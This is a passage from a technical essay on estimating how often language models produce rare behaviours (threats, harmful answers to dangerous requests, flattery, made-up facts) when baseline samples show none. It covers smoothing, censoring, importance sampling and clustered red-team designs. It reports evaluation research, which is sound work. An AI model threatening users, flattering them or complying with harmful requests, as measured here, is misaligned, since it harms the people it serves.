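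Gale and Sampson recommend Good–Turing estimation, which, unlike additive smoothing, uses the number of items seen exactly once. If many items have occurred only once, many others are probably missing from the sample. The method estimates the total probability of unseen items as the number of items seen once divided by the sample size. In their example, a database of 30,902 sound patterns contains 120 that occur once, so the estimate is 120/30,902, or 0.39%. They would expect about 39 of the next 10,000 patterns to be unfamiliar.

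An evaluator could apply Good-Turing estimation to a baseline sorted into many kinds of behaviour. If 6 kinds appeared exactly once in 200 outputs, the method would estimate that about 3% of future outputs will show a kind not yet seen. But it doesn't divide that 3% between threats and other unseen kinds, as Gale and Sampson acknowledge. If each output is labelled only as a threat or not, neither label has occurred exactly once, so the estimate for threats is zero again.

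### Where smoothing is defensible

Language modellers compared smoothing methods by how well each model predicted text kept out of training, so a poor constant produced a poor score. An evaluator with a single baseline in which the behaviour never occurs has no comparable way to check the constant.

Smoothing is easier to defend when the evaluator only needs a ranking. In *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) ranked words by how well they distinguished advice that changed an AI agent's next action from advice that did not. They divided each word's smoothed log-odds ratio by its standard error, which moves rare words down the list. Words such as "without", "remains" and "fails" ranked near the top.

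Wang and colleagues used the list to form the hypothesis that warnings of failure change the agent's action, then tested it separately, so the test did not depend on the individual scores being accurate. A grader model judged 400 pieces of advice that had changed the action and 400 that had not. It found such warnings in 76.8% of the first group and 29.0% of the second.

Replacing a zero baseline rate with a tiny floor can misrank prompts. Suppose one prompt produces a behaviour in 1 of 200 outputs, against 0 of 200 at baseline, and another produces it in 100 of 200, against 1 of 200. With a floor of 10^−12, the log ratio is 22.3 nats for the first prompt and 4.6 for the second, so the prompt that produced the behaviour only once ranks higher. Add-half smoothing reverses the order, giving 1.1 and 4.2. Dividing these smoothed values by their standard errors gives 0.7 and 5.2, which separates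 the prompts further.

A floor is appropriate in code that would otherwise crash on the logarithm of zero. Replacing the zero with a tiny constant keeps the calculation running, and this is harmless if the final result doesn't depend on the constant. The evaluator can check by making the constant a thousand times smaller and rerunning the analysis. A reported log-ratio that uses the floor as its baseline rate fails this check, because it rises by 6.9 nats.

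A floor, read as a statement about the model, is far stronger than the data support. To put a 95% upper bound of 10^−6 on the baseline rate, the evaluator would need about three million samples without the behaviour, and a bound of 10^−12 would need about three trillion. The floor also does not depend on the sample size, so 0 of 20 and 0 of 20,000 get the same figure.

### Capped log-ratios and their averages

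A cap is a maximum log-ratio. The evaluator replaces any higher value, including infinity, with the cap. With a cap of 5 nats, a prompt that produces the behaviour scores 5 if the behaviour never occurs in the baseline samples.

The data may not even support reading that score as "at least 5", a log-ratio censored at the cap. In the running example, the two-bound method gives a log-ratio of at least 2.56 nats, a limit that does not depend on the cap. A faithful record would be "at least 2.56", with the cap left out.

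The cap is most misleading when log-ratios are averaged. Suppose an evaluator tests a prompt on ten inputs. Six have finite log-ratios of 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3 nats, and for the other four the behaviour never occurs in the baseline samples.

| Cap | Mean of the ten | Median of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| 5 nats | 3.2 nats | 3 nats |
| 10 nats | 5.2 nats | 3 nats |
| 26.4 nats | 11.8 nats | 3 nats |

The third cap is the log-ratio that a floor of 10^−12 produces when p1 is 30%, so code with that floor applies this cap even if nobody chose it. Four of the ten values are at the cap, so each extra nat of cap adds 0.4 nats to the mean. The choice of cap can therefore reverse a comparison between prompts. A second prompt with a log-ratio of 4 on all ten inputs has a larger mean than the first if the cap is 5, but a smaller one if the cap is 10.

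Dropping the four inputs gives a mean of 2 nats, which is no better because it excludes the inputs where the behaviour was too rare to appear in the baseline samples. These inputs are likely to include the largest effects.

The median stays at 3 because it depends only on the middle of the list, and the capped values are all at the top. This median is correct if all four true log-ratios are at least 3. If the data show only that each is at least 2.56, the median could be as low as 2.56, and the evaluator should report it as between 2.6 and 3. If six of the ten baselines had been empty, the median would itself be a capped value, and the data would set no upper limit on it.

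Replacing each of the four censored values with its 95% lower bound of 2.56 gives a lower limit of 2.2 nats on the mean. There is no upper limit. By the Bonferroni inequality, the four bounds hold jointly with at least 80% confidence. The limit on the mean also treats the six finite log-ratios as exact.

### What environmental chemists learned about substitution

Environmental chemists have a related problem. When a pollutant's concentration is below the instrument's detection limit, the laboratory can't measure it and reports a "non-detect", such as "less than 2 micrograms per litre". For decades, many analysts replaced each non-detect with half the detection limit and then calculated means and trends as usual.

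Dennis Helsel, a statistician who worked on water quality, attacked the practice in *Fabricating Data* (2006). His main objection is that detection limits vary between laboratories and over time, so the substituted values change with them, which can create a false trend or hide a real one. Helsel recommends methods from survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients who are still alive when a study ends. These methods use "less than 2" without replacing it with a number.

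A baseline count of zero resembles a measurement below a detection limit, where the limit depends on the number of samples. Replacing the zero with half the rule-of-three bound gives a baseline rate of 0.75% for 200 samples and 0.075% for 2,000. An evaluator who found no occurrences in 200 samples last year and none in 2,000 this year would then report a tenfold fall in the baseline rate, solely because the second sample was larger.

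Substitution is simple, and with few non-detects the choice of value hardly changes a mean concentration. This defence is weaker for log-ratios. A value substituted for a concentration below 2 can be wrong by at most 2, because the true concentration lies between 0 and 2, whereas a log-ratio known only to be above 2.56 has no upper limit, so the error can be any size.

With enough inputs, the evaluator can use Helsel's methods. One is to assume that the true log-ratios follow a normal distribution and find the mean and standard deviation that make the data most probable. Each finite value contributes the density at that point, and each censored value contributes the probability of exceeding its limit. For the ten inputs, with the four empty baselines entered as "at least 2.56", the fitted mean is 2.5 nats.

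That calculation uses no cap, but the normal assumption plays a similar role less visibly, because it determines how far the four unseen values are likely to lie above 2.56. Six finite values are too few to test that assumption, and a distribution with a longer upper tail would fit about as well and give a higher mean. For a single prompt on a single input, there is no distribution to fit, and the evaluator has only the bound.

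### Limits from a short list of token probabilities

Some interfaces return the model's probabilities as well as its text, but only for the few most likely tokens at each position. If the token of interest is missing from the list, its probability is another censored value. It isn't zero, and the list gives two upper limits:

- It can't exceed the smallest probability on the list, or it would have been listed.
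- It can't exceed what remains after subtracting all the listed probabilities from 1.

When an interface returns only the most likely tokens, a missing token's probability can't exceed the smallest returned probability or the total probability left over, whichever is lower. Suppose the interface returns five tokens with probabilities of 95%, 3%, 1%, 0.5% and 0.2%. The smallest is 0.2% and the remainder is 0.3%, so any missing token has a probability of at most 0.2%. If the prompt raises a missing token to 30%, the ratio is at least 150, which is a log ratio of at least 5.0 nats.

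If the interface reports the probabilities accurately, these limits need no confidence level, because they follow from arithmetic, not sampling. Rounding can matter for the remainder because it is a small difference between two numbers close to 1.

The limit depends on the other probabilities in the list, so it varies as Helsel's detection limit does. If the five probabilities were 95%, 4%, 0.7%, 0.2% and 0.08%, the remainder would be 0.02% and the same token would have a ratio of at least 1,500. Its true probability could be 0.01% in both cases. An evaluator who recorded the limits as measurements would conclude that the prompt had ten times the effect in the second case, when the only difference was that the model assigned more probability to its leading tokens.

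A longer list helps most when the probabilities are spread out. If m tokens are listed, a missing token has a probability of at most 1/(m + 1), because every listed token is at least as likely. This limit is 17% for five tokens and 4.8% for twenty. When a few tokens have most of the probability, the actual limit is far lower.

Behaviours rarely depend on one token. If a threat could open with any of a hundred missing tokens, the limit on their combined probability is the remainder, 0.3% in the first list, because a hundred times the single-token limit of 0.2% is larger. A threat could also open with a listed token such as "I", and the limit does not cover that case.

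The limit is more useful when the evaluator wants the probability of one particular sentence. That probability is the product of the sentence's token probabilities, each given the text before it, so the evaluator can multiply the listed values, using the upper limit for any missing token. The result is an upper limit on the sentence's baseline probability, and dividing the sentence's probability under the prompt by this limit gives a lower limit on the ratio. If the evaluator's code instead replaces each missing log-probability with −100, a single missing token adds nearly 100 nats to the log-ratio, far more than any of the floors in the first table.

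## Estimating the baseline from token probabilities

An evaluator with access to the model's token probabilities can calculate the baseline probability of an exact threat, even if no threat appears in the baseline samples. They take a threat that the prompted model produced, place the same words after the baseline input, and multiply the probabilities of its tokens. Software usually reports the natural logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities, which the evaluator adds instead. A five-token threat with log-probabilities of −6.2, −2.1, −0.9, −0.7 and −0.2 has a total of −10.1, or a probability of about 4 × 10^−5. Sampling would produce this text about once in 24,000 draws, but scoring it takes a single pass through the model.

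Under plain sampling this probability is always positive, so the ratio between the conditions is finite for each output. But p0 is the rate of a behaviour, and the evaluator has seen only some of the many outputs that can show it. In the example below, only three outputs count as threats.

| Output | Prompted probability | Baseline probability | Ratio | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 10^−6 | 200,000 | 12.2 nats |
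| B | 0.08 | 4 × 10^−5 | 2,000 | 7.6 nats |
| C | 0.02 | 10^−7 | 200,000 | 12.2 nats |
| Any threat | 0.30 | 4.11 × 10^−5 | 7,300 | 8.9 nats |

The prompted total is 30%, as in the running example, and a set of 200 baseline samples would contain no threats 99% of the time.

### A lower limit on p0 from known outputs

A single draw can produce only one output, so the probabilities of distinct outputs can be added. The sum over any set of outputs that show the behaviour is therefore a lower limit on p0, and dividing p1 by that sum gives an upper limit on the ratio. An evaluator who knows only A and C gets a baseline rate of at least 1.1 × 10^−6 and a ratio of at most 270,000. Adding B lowers the limit on the ratio to 7,300.

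Counts alone can't give this upper limit when the behaviour never occurs in the baseline samples. The evaluator can find the outputs by any method, provided each one counts only once in the sum. The sum has no sampling error, so the only statistical uncertainty is in p1. With 60 occurrences in 200 samples, the one-sided 95% upper bound on p1 is 35.8%, so the ratio is at most 8,700 with 95% confidence.

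The sum is nearly useless for long outputs. If the tokens of a 100-token threat have an average log-probability of −0.7, the whole text has a probability of about 4 × 10^−31, and sixty such texts add up to only about 2 × 10^−29. The evaluator can get a better estimate by scoring only the opening words, up to the point where the threat has occurred, because their probability includes every possible continuation.

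*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* bases a search algorithm on this idea. The algorithm treats the possible outputs as a tree that branches at every token. It repeatedly extends the branch with the highest score, which combines the branch's probability with how closely the model's internal state resembles its state during harmful answers. When a partial answer counts as harmful, the algorithm adds that branch's probability to the total and stops extending it. A poor scoring rule slows the search but can't make the total exceed the true rate.

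The experiments used a very small budget of 1,000 generated tokens per setting. For one request about explosives, ordinary sampling from Microsoft's Phi-4 found no harmful answers, and the Clopper–Pearson upper limit was 28.4% at a temperature of 1.0 with the 20 most likely tokens allowed at each step. The search gave a lower limit of 3 × 10^−14. If a prompt raised the rate to 30%, the ratio could be as low as about 1 or as high as about 10 trillion. A similar request to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gave limits of 4 × 10^−7 and 5.2%, a narrower range that still spans five orders of magnitude. The lower limits prove that the behaviour is possible but give little information about how common it is.

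The guarantee also requires that no later text can reverse the grader's decision. That holds for the keyword lists that defined harm in both of these cases, because a forbidden word stays in the answer once it has appeared. The requirement may not hold for threats, because an output that opens with "I will find you" could turn out to be a line from a short story.

### Importance sampling from the prompted condition

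Importance sampling estimates the whole of p0 from a sample. Write p0(y) and p1(y) for the baseline and prompted probabilities of an output y. The baseline rate is the sum of p0(y) over all outputs that show the behaviour, and multiplying and dividing each term by p1(y) leaves it unchanged:

p0 = Σ p0(y) = Σ p1(y) × [ p0(y) / p1(y) ].

The last expression is an average over prompted outputs, in which an output contributes its weight, w(y) = p0(y)/p1(y), if it shows the behaviour and zero otherwise. The evaluator can therefore estimate p0 in four steps:

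1. Draw n1 outputs with the prompt.
2. Have the grader pick out those that show the behaviour.
3. Score each of these under both conditions and divide to get its weight.
4. Add the weights and divide by n1, the number of all prompted outputs.

In the three-output example, 200 prompted draws would contain about 40 copies of A, 16 of B and 4 of C. Each copy of A or C has a weight of 5 × 10^−6, and each copy of B has a weight of 5 × 10^−4. The weights of all 60 copies add up to 0.00822, and dividing by 200 gives 4.11 × 10^−5, the true rate. The counts would vary in real samples, giving the estimate a standard error of about 23% of the true rate. It would take about 450,000 outputs to get the same precision by sampling the baseline directly.

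The estimate is unbiased if the prompted model can produce every threat that the baseline can. Its precision depends on the proposal, the distribution that supplies the samples. *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) calls the choice of proposal the key design problem. The ideal proposal would produce only threats, in the same proportions as the baseline does, and every weight would then equal p0. Evaluators usually can't sample from that distribution, because they would need to know the baseline's threats already. An evaluator studying a prompt can use the prompted model as the proposal, since it produces threats 30% of the time. But the prompt wasn't designed for this purpose and may favour threats that the baseline would almost never make.

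The estimate gives a guaranteed lower limit on p0 even with a bad proposal. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds 20 times its average at most 5% of the time. The estimate's average is p0, so p0 is at least one-twentieth of the estimate with 95% confidence. In the example, this lower limit is 2.1 × 10^−6, so the ratio is at most 146,000 if p1 is exactly 30%. The sum of the three outputs gives a much tighter limit, but this method also works for long texts. It gives no matching upper limit on p0, because the estimate can be far too low when the sample misses an important output.

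### Why the average per-output log-ratio is too high

It's tempting to skip the weights, calculate ln(p1(y)/p0(y)) for each of the 60 threats, and report the average. In the example this gives

(40 × 12.2 + 16 × 7.6 + 4 × 12.2) / 60 = 11.0 nats,

while the true log-ratio for the behaviour is 8.9. As ratios, these are about 59,000 and 7,300.

More samples won't close the gap. Among prompted outputs that show the behaviour, y has probability p1(y)/p1, so the average weight is

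Σ [ p1(y) / p1 ] × [ p0(y) / p1(y) ] = p0 / p1.

Jensen's inequality states that the average of a set of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average, because the logarithm curves downward. Applied to the weights, it gives

average of ln w(y) ≤ ln(p0 / p1).

Changing the sign of both sides reverses the inequality:

average of ln( p1(y) / p0(y) ) ≥ ln(p1 / p0).

The two sides are equal only if the prompt multiplies the probability of every threat by the same factor. Here it doesn't, since two-thirds of threats are A with the prompt, while 97% are B without it. The extra 2.1 nats are the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two mixes of threats, which measures how much they differ. The per-output average therefore combines the increase in how often threats occur with the change in their wording. An evaluator who wants to know how much more often the model threatens users needs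 only the increase.

The excess tends to be larger for long outputs, since each token adds variation to the log-ratio. If the log-ratios of the threats followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 nats, their average would be too high by 4.5 nats, or a factor of 90.

The average is still an upper limit on the behaviour's log-ratio, even if the baseline has threats that the prompt never produces, since those can only raise p0 and so lower the log-ratio. With 60 threats in the example, the average's standard error is 0.26 nats, so the evaluator could report a log-ratio of at most about 11.4 with roughly 95% confidence. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann describes another lower bound on a behaviour's probability, which uses samples from a separate proposal model. Her organisation, Transluce, uses this "propensity bound" to train agents that search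 for rare behaviours, because it gives them a signal even when the behaviour almost never appears.

### How the estimates compare with brute-force sampling

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ran an early test of such methods on language models. They ran very small models at temperature 0 on random token sequences, so only the inputs were random, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's most likely next token. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and measured the true values with about 4.3 billion random inputs per model and input type. Each method was then limited to 65,536 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

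Importance sampling did better than methods that fit a distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores and extrapolate into its tail, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. But importance sampling gives an estimate of zero unless at least one sampled input produces the token. Wu and Hilton's measure of error is undefined at zero, so before scoring they replaced each estimate x with ax^c + b, choosing a, b and c to fit the known true probabilities. The constant b sets a minimum for the adjusted estimates. An evaluator who never sees the behaviour in the baseline samples couldn't choose b this way, because they don't know the true probability.

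In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied a problem much closer to the running example, estimating how often a model would give a harmful answer if sampled repeatedly on a fixed input. For their proposal, they altered each model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, and tuned the alteration on a tenth of the requests to keep the weights stable. They tested five models on 313 harmful requests, comparing estimates from 1,000 proposal samples with brute-force estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples.

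Most of the estimates agreed well. Angell and colleagues report matching brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and estimating rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also measured how often two models flattered users or made up facts, using 20 leading questions for each trait. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, with a larger advantage for flattery, the rarer trait.

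These results are less informative about empty baselines than the headline result suggests, because the accuracy comparison left out every request for which brute force found no harmful answers and raised any estimate below 10^−6 to that value. Brute force is also a rough standard for rare behaviour. One harmful answer in 10,000 gives a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval from 0.00025% to 0.056%, a factor of about 220, so agreement with brute force at that level is weak evidence of accuracy.

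Some of the published estimates are far too small to check by sampling. For one request, the estimate for Phi-4 is 5 × 10^−12. To show by sampling that the rate is no higher than that, an evaluator would need about 600 billion outputs, all without the behaviour. For the same request, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B is exactly zero, so importance sampling doesn't always solve the original problem of a zero baseline. Each estimate also applies only to one exact wording of the input. When Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite the request 25 ways, the highest estimate for Phi-4 was 0.15%, or 300 million times the original.

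In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri took requests that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model refused in all of 100 samples and tried to predict which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000. They blended the model with a less cautious copy in varying proportions and measured how often each blend complied. The logarithm of that rate falls roughly in a straight line as the blend approaches the original model, so they extended the line to estimate the original's rate. With up to 30 times fewer samples, this method separated the requests the model would sometimes comply with from the rest as well as ordinary sampling did. It also did better than importance sampling.

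Their score measures only whether the method ranks the requests correctly. A method could rank every request correctly and still get every rate wrong by a factor of 100, which would make the ratio wrong by the same factor. They also acknowledge that the straight line is an observed pattern that isn't guaranteed to hold. When too few blends comply to fit a line, the method returns 10^−6, which is another floor.

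How to score a rare-event estimate is a problem in its own right, since the usual measures based on ratios or logarithms are undefined when the estimate is zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a loss that stays finite. If the true probability is q and the estimate is p, the loss is

∫ (t − q) / (t + ε)^α dt, from t = q to t = p.

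The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and α sets the penalty for underestimating relative to overestimating. The two penalties are about equal at α = 1.5, and higher values penalise underestimates more.

On Wu and Hilton's test data, the best method depended on α. Parulekar and Liu's own method, which reaches the rare event through a series of less rare ones, came first or nearly tied when both errors were penalised about equally. When underestimates were penalised much more, an extrapolation method did best because it tended to estimate too high. The importance sampling methods often gave zero for the rarest tokens. For an evaluator measuring a prompt's effect, an underestimate of p0 is the worse error because it exaggerates the ratio, so the ranking under the heavier penalty for underestimates is more relevant.

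Under the new loss, the penalty for an estimate of zero still depends on ε. For α = 2, it is about q/ε when ε is much smaller than q, so halving ε doubles the penalty. This dependence is less harmful than a floor in a reported log-ratio, because ε affects only the comparison between methods. But a ranking that includes zero estimates should come with the value of ε.

### When a few weights dominate

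In the three-output example, B contributes 97% of the importance sampling estimate. This matters little when B makes up 8% of prompted outputs. Suppose instead the prompted probabilities of A, B and C are 0.279, 0.001 and 0.02, with the baseline unchanged. The prompted total is still 30% and the true log-ratio still 8.9.

Now 82% of samples of 200 prompted outputs contain no B. In those samples, the estimate of p0 is about 1.1 × 10^−6, 37 times too low, and the estimated log-ratio is 12.5. If B appears once, its weight of 0.04 raises the estimate to about 2 × 10^−4, five times too high. The method is unbiased because the rare, large overestimates balance the common underestimates, but an evaluator who runs it once will usually exaggerate the prompt's effect.

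The standard error doesn't show the problem. In a typical sample without B, it would be about 11% of the estimate, because the weights of A and C are nearly equal. The zero-width interval for an empty baseline understates uncertainty in the same way.

A common check is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which falls when a few weights are much larger than the rest. A low value is a good reason to distrust an estimate. In the original example, the effective size is 17 for the 60 threats. But a high value is no reason to trust an estimate, because in the altered example a sample that misses B has an effective size of 59, almost the maximum.

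The evaluator can reduce the problem by using the prompt only for the first few tokens of each output and letting the baseline model write the rest. The later tokens then have the same probability under both distributions, so they cancel out of the weight. Angell and colleagues do this with their altered models and also blend each altered model's token probabilities with the original's. They found that a stronger alteration produced more harmful answers but moved the proposal further from the original model, which made the weights more variable.

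Grading errors can also produce a dominant weight. If the grader wrongly marks a harmless output as a threat, and that output is equally likely in both conditions, its weight is 1. One such error in 200 outputs adds 0.5 percentage points to the estimate, more than 100 times the true rate in the example. It would be worth having a person read the outputs with the largest weights before reporting anything.

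### Baseline phrasings the prompt never produces

A prompt that tells the model to be a menacing pirate will mostly produce threats in pirate language. If the baseline model ever threatens anyone, it will probably do so in ordinary English. Those plain threats are so improbable under the prompt that they will almost never appear among the prompted outputs, and the estimate will cover only the pirate threats. The estimate is therefore effectively a lower limit on p0, and the ratio calculated from it is an upper limit.

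Pooling the samples from both conditions helps. With 200 outputs from each, the evaluator can treat all 400 as draws from an equal mixture, and give each threat the weight

p0(y) / [ ½ p0(y) + ½ p1(y) ].

This weight cannot exceed 2, and the estimate is unbiased even for threats that only the baseline can produce. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that importance sampling with a mixture is often called umbrella sampling. In the running example, however, the 200 baseline outputs contain no threats, so pooling barely changes the estimate, which still leaves out any plain threats that did not appear in those outputs.

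Scoring therefore leaves the upper bound on p0 at 1.49%. A high estimate from token probabilities would be evidence that p0 is well above zero, but a low one can't rule out threats worded differently. The lower limit on the ratio, 13, still has to come from the counts, while the token probabilities supply the upper limit.

### Hidden log-probabilities and mismatched decoding

All of these calculations require the probability of a given text after the baseline input. Some commercial interfaces don't return log-probabilities, and others return them only for text the model has just generated, so the evaluator can't use them to score a prompted threat under the baseline. Angell and colleagues' method also requires the model's weights.

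The published alternatives each have a restriction. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift sampling effort to partial outputs that seem likely to lead to the rare event. This needs no proposal model, but they use the model's internal representations to choose the partial outputs, so the method can't be used as described on a closed model either. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only the model's replies. However, they estimate how often an artificial distribution of prompts leads to extreme behaviour, such as very long answers, when the model always picks the most likely token. They don't estimate how often one fixed input produces threats.

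Log-probabilities used to estimate the baseline have to describe the distribution that produced the samples. Interfaces often report them for a temperature of 1, whatever temperature the evaluator used to generate text. This can cause a large error if, for example, a threat depends on one token that has a probability of 0.1% at a temperature of 1, and a single alternative has the other 99.9%. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities are proportional to the squares of those values, so the token's probability falls to about one in a million. An evaluator who sampled at 0.5 but used the log-probabilities for 1 would overstate the threat's baseline rate about a thousandfold.

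Truncation makes the difference even larger. Top-p sampling at 0.95 would discard the 0.1% token, so the true baseline rate would be exactly zero and the true ratio infinite, even though the log-probabilities give a finite ratio. The search in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* avoids this mismatch by applying the chosen temperature and number of allowed tokens when it calculates probabilities, so its lower limits hold only for those settings.

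The evaluator can avoid the mismatch by sampling at a temperature of 1 without truncation in both conditions, so that the reported log-probabilities apply directly. If the deployed model uses other settings, the evaluator needs every token's probability at each step to recalculate the log-probabilities. The score should also include the token that ends the output, unless the output stopped at the length limit.

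## When the number of samples overstates the evidence

The rule-of-three bound, 3/n, is only as reliable as n. The bounds on the baseline rate, and the limits on the ratio that depend on them, rest on four assumptions:

- The outputs are independent draws.
- Either every output has the same chance of showing the behaviour, or the evaluator picked the inputs at random from a defined population and wants the average rate over it.
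- The grader recognises the behaviour whenever it occurs.
- The evaluator chose the behaviour, the prompt and the number of samples before seeing any results.

The running example meets the first two conditions because all 200 baseline outputs come from one input. Most evaluations use many inputs, and 1,000 outputs may then provide as little evidence as 50 independent ones.

### Fifty test prompts with twenty outputs each

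Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate the average baseline rate of threats over all the requests a customer-service model might receive. They pick 50 of these requests at random, draw 20 outputs for each, and find no threats. For 1,000 clean outputs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3%.

But a request that provokes one threat will probably provoke others, so 20 outputs for the same request partly repeat each other. If each request always or never led to a threat, the other 19 outputs would add no information after the first, and the evaluator would effectively have 50 observations.

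The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this repetition. Anglin defines it as the variance between clusters (here, test prompts) divided by the total variance. It is 0 if all test prompts have the same rate, and 1 if each one always or never produces the behaviour. With m outputs per test prompt, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

and dividing the number of outputs by it gives the effective sample size. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 1,000 outputs count as 208 and the bound rises to 1.4%. If ρ is 1, they count as 50 and the bound is 6%.

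*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, uses the ecologist Hurlbert's term "pseudoreplication" for treating related samples as independent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups each test prompt with its paraphrases and all their outputs, and estimates that treating the outputs as independent would inflate one effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

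Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that using the design effect in a bound for a zero count is only an approximation, because the design effect describes the variance of an average. She recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the rates of the test prompts follow a beta distribution. The table compares the two approaches for 50 test prompts with 20 clean outputs each.

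| Correlation ρ | Effective outputs | Rule of three on the effective outputs | Beta-binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 0.077 | 406 | 0.74% | 0.50% |
| 0.2 | 208 | 1.4% | 0.79% |
| 0.258 | 169 | 1.8% | 0.93% |
| 0.9 | 55 | 5.4% | 4.3% |
| 1 | 50 | 6.0% | 5.8% |

The approximation is too cautious in the middle of the table, where it gives a bound of 1.4%. With a correlation of 0.2, the bound is highest when a few test prompts have a rate of about 21% and the rest have a rate of zero. In that case it is 1.2%.

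Three of the correlations come from published measurements of other outcomes. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) found a correlation of 0.077 for ten runs on each of 36 facts. Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Gets Named*, asked chatbots to recommend estate agents, car sellers and insurance brokers, and recorded whether they named a person. The correlation was 0.258, so 2,400 answers to 120 questions were equivalent to 407 independent answers. Those answers came from four models, and the correlation within a single model may well be higher. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.9 among variants of the same question on industrial maintenance.

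All of these outcomes were fairly common, so the figures may not apply to a rare behaviour. The correlation cannot exceed the behaviour's highest rate on any test prompt. A correlation of 0.2 is therefore possible only if some requests produce a threat at least one time in five, which is plausible for a behaviour with a specific trigger but not for one that appears at random.

Drawing more outputs for the same test prompts soon stops helping. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) notes that the effective number of observations per item can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between observations of the same item. If ρ is 0.2, 50 test prompts count as at most 250 independent outputs by this measure. One output for each of 1,000 randomly chosen test prompts would give the 0.3% bound whatever the correlation.

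The evaluator also has to count events and samples in the same unit. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 test prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of such responses. Readers can calculate the share of prompts that produced at least one, but not the share of all responses that were harmful, which is the rate users would encounter.

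When a human tester adapts each attempt to the model's last reply, even separate test prompts aren't separate trials. Kaur counts a hundred such attempts as one trial, and a second trial would have to start over with a different tester or random seed.

### Why the zeros can't supply the correlation

ρ cannot be estimated from the data when every output is clean. The variance between test prompts and the total variance are then both zero, so the correlation is zero divided by zero.

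Two standard corrections for clustering give zero uncertainty when every baseline score is zero. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a clustered standard error, which sums products of the scores' deviations from their mean. Those deviations are all zero here, so the standard error is zero. The library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole clusters in its bootstrap. This is right for repeated outputs, but every resample contains only zeros, so the interval has zero width, as it does with the ordinary bootstrap.

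More data of the same kind wouldn't show how strongly outputs from the same request are correlated. If p0 is one in a million, 1,000 clean outputs are almost certain whether all requests share that rate or one request in a million always produces a threat. The correlation is nearly 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

A Bayesian model can include the correlation as another unknown. In simulations of clustered questions by Bowyer and colleagues, only a model of this kind kept its stated coverage at every sample size, unlike the Clopper–Pearson and Wilson intervals, which assume independence. When no events are observed, however, the model's result depends heavily on the prior for the correlation, much as the Bayesian upper limit on the ratio depends on the prior for p0.

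An evaluator could instead estimate the correlation from the prompted condition, where the behaviour does occur, but the prompt may change the correlation. An instruction to threaten everyone, for example, could make the rate nearly equal across test prompts even if it varies widely in the baseline. The safest choice is to count each test prompt once and report an upper bound of 5.8%. This bound needs no estimate of ρ, because the first outputs for the 50 test prompts are independent of one another and were all clean.

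### Fixed test prompts or a wider population

The 0.3% bound is correct if the evaluator wants only the average rate over these 50 test prompts. With the prompts fixed, the outputs are independent, so the chance that all 1,000 are clean is at most (1 − p)^1000, where p is that average rate. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US standards institute, likewise distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions, which needs a different interval.

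The wider bound applies only to the population the evaluator drew the test prompts from. Kaur compared two widely used benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. Average text similarity was about 0.18 within the benchmarks and 0.06 between the benchmarks and the user queries. Most of the user queries were ordinary, so, as Kaur acknowledges, this doesn't show that the benchmarks are unlike real attacks. But without some assumption linking the test prompts to real use, finding no occurrences in the test puts no limit on the rate in deployment.

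Even small changes in wording can matter. For one of the requests that Angell and colleagues reworded, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated rate of harmful answers rose from zero to 14%.

They also showed that one output per request provides little information. They ran their 313 harmful requests once with greedy decoding, then sampled each request 10,000 times at a temperature of 1.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy output | Requests with at least one harmful output in 10,000 |
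|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the count rose from about 5 requests to about 232. The comparison changes both the decoding method and the number of samples, because greedy decoding would give the same answer every time. The right-hand column also doesn't show how often the models misbehave. A request that draws a harmful response 1 time in 10,000 has a 63% chance of being counted there.

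Grading errors matter at this scale too. If a grader wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless outputs, those errors alone would put about 63% of requests in the right-hand column. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the actual grader makes fewer errors than this hypothetical one on most requests, at least for Olmo's outputs. The result is still good evidence that requests with no harmful output in a handful of samples often have a harmful-output rate above zero.

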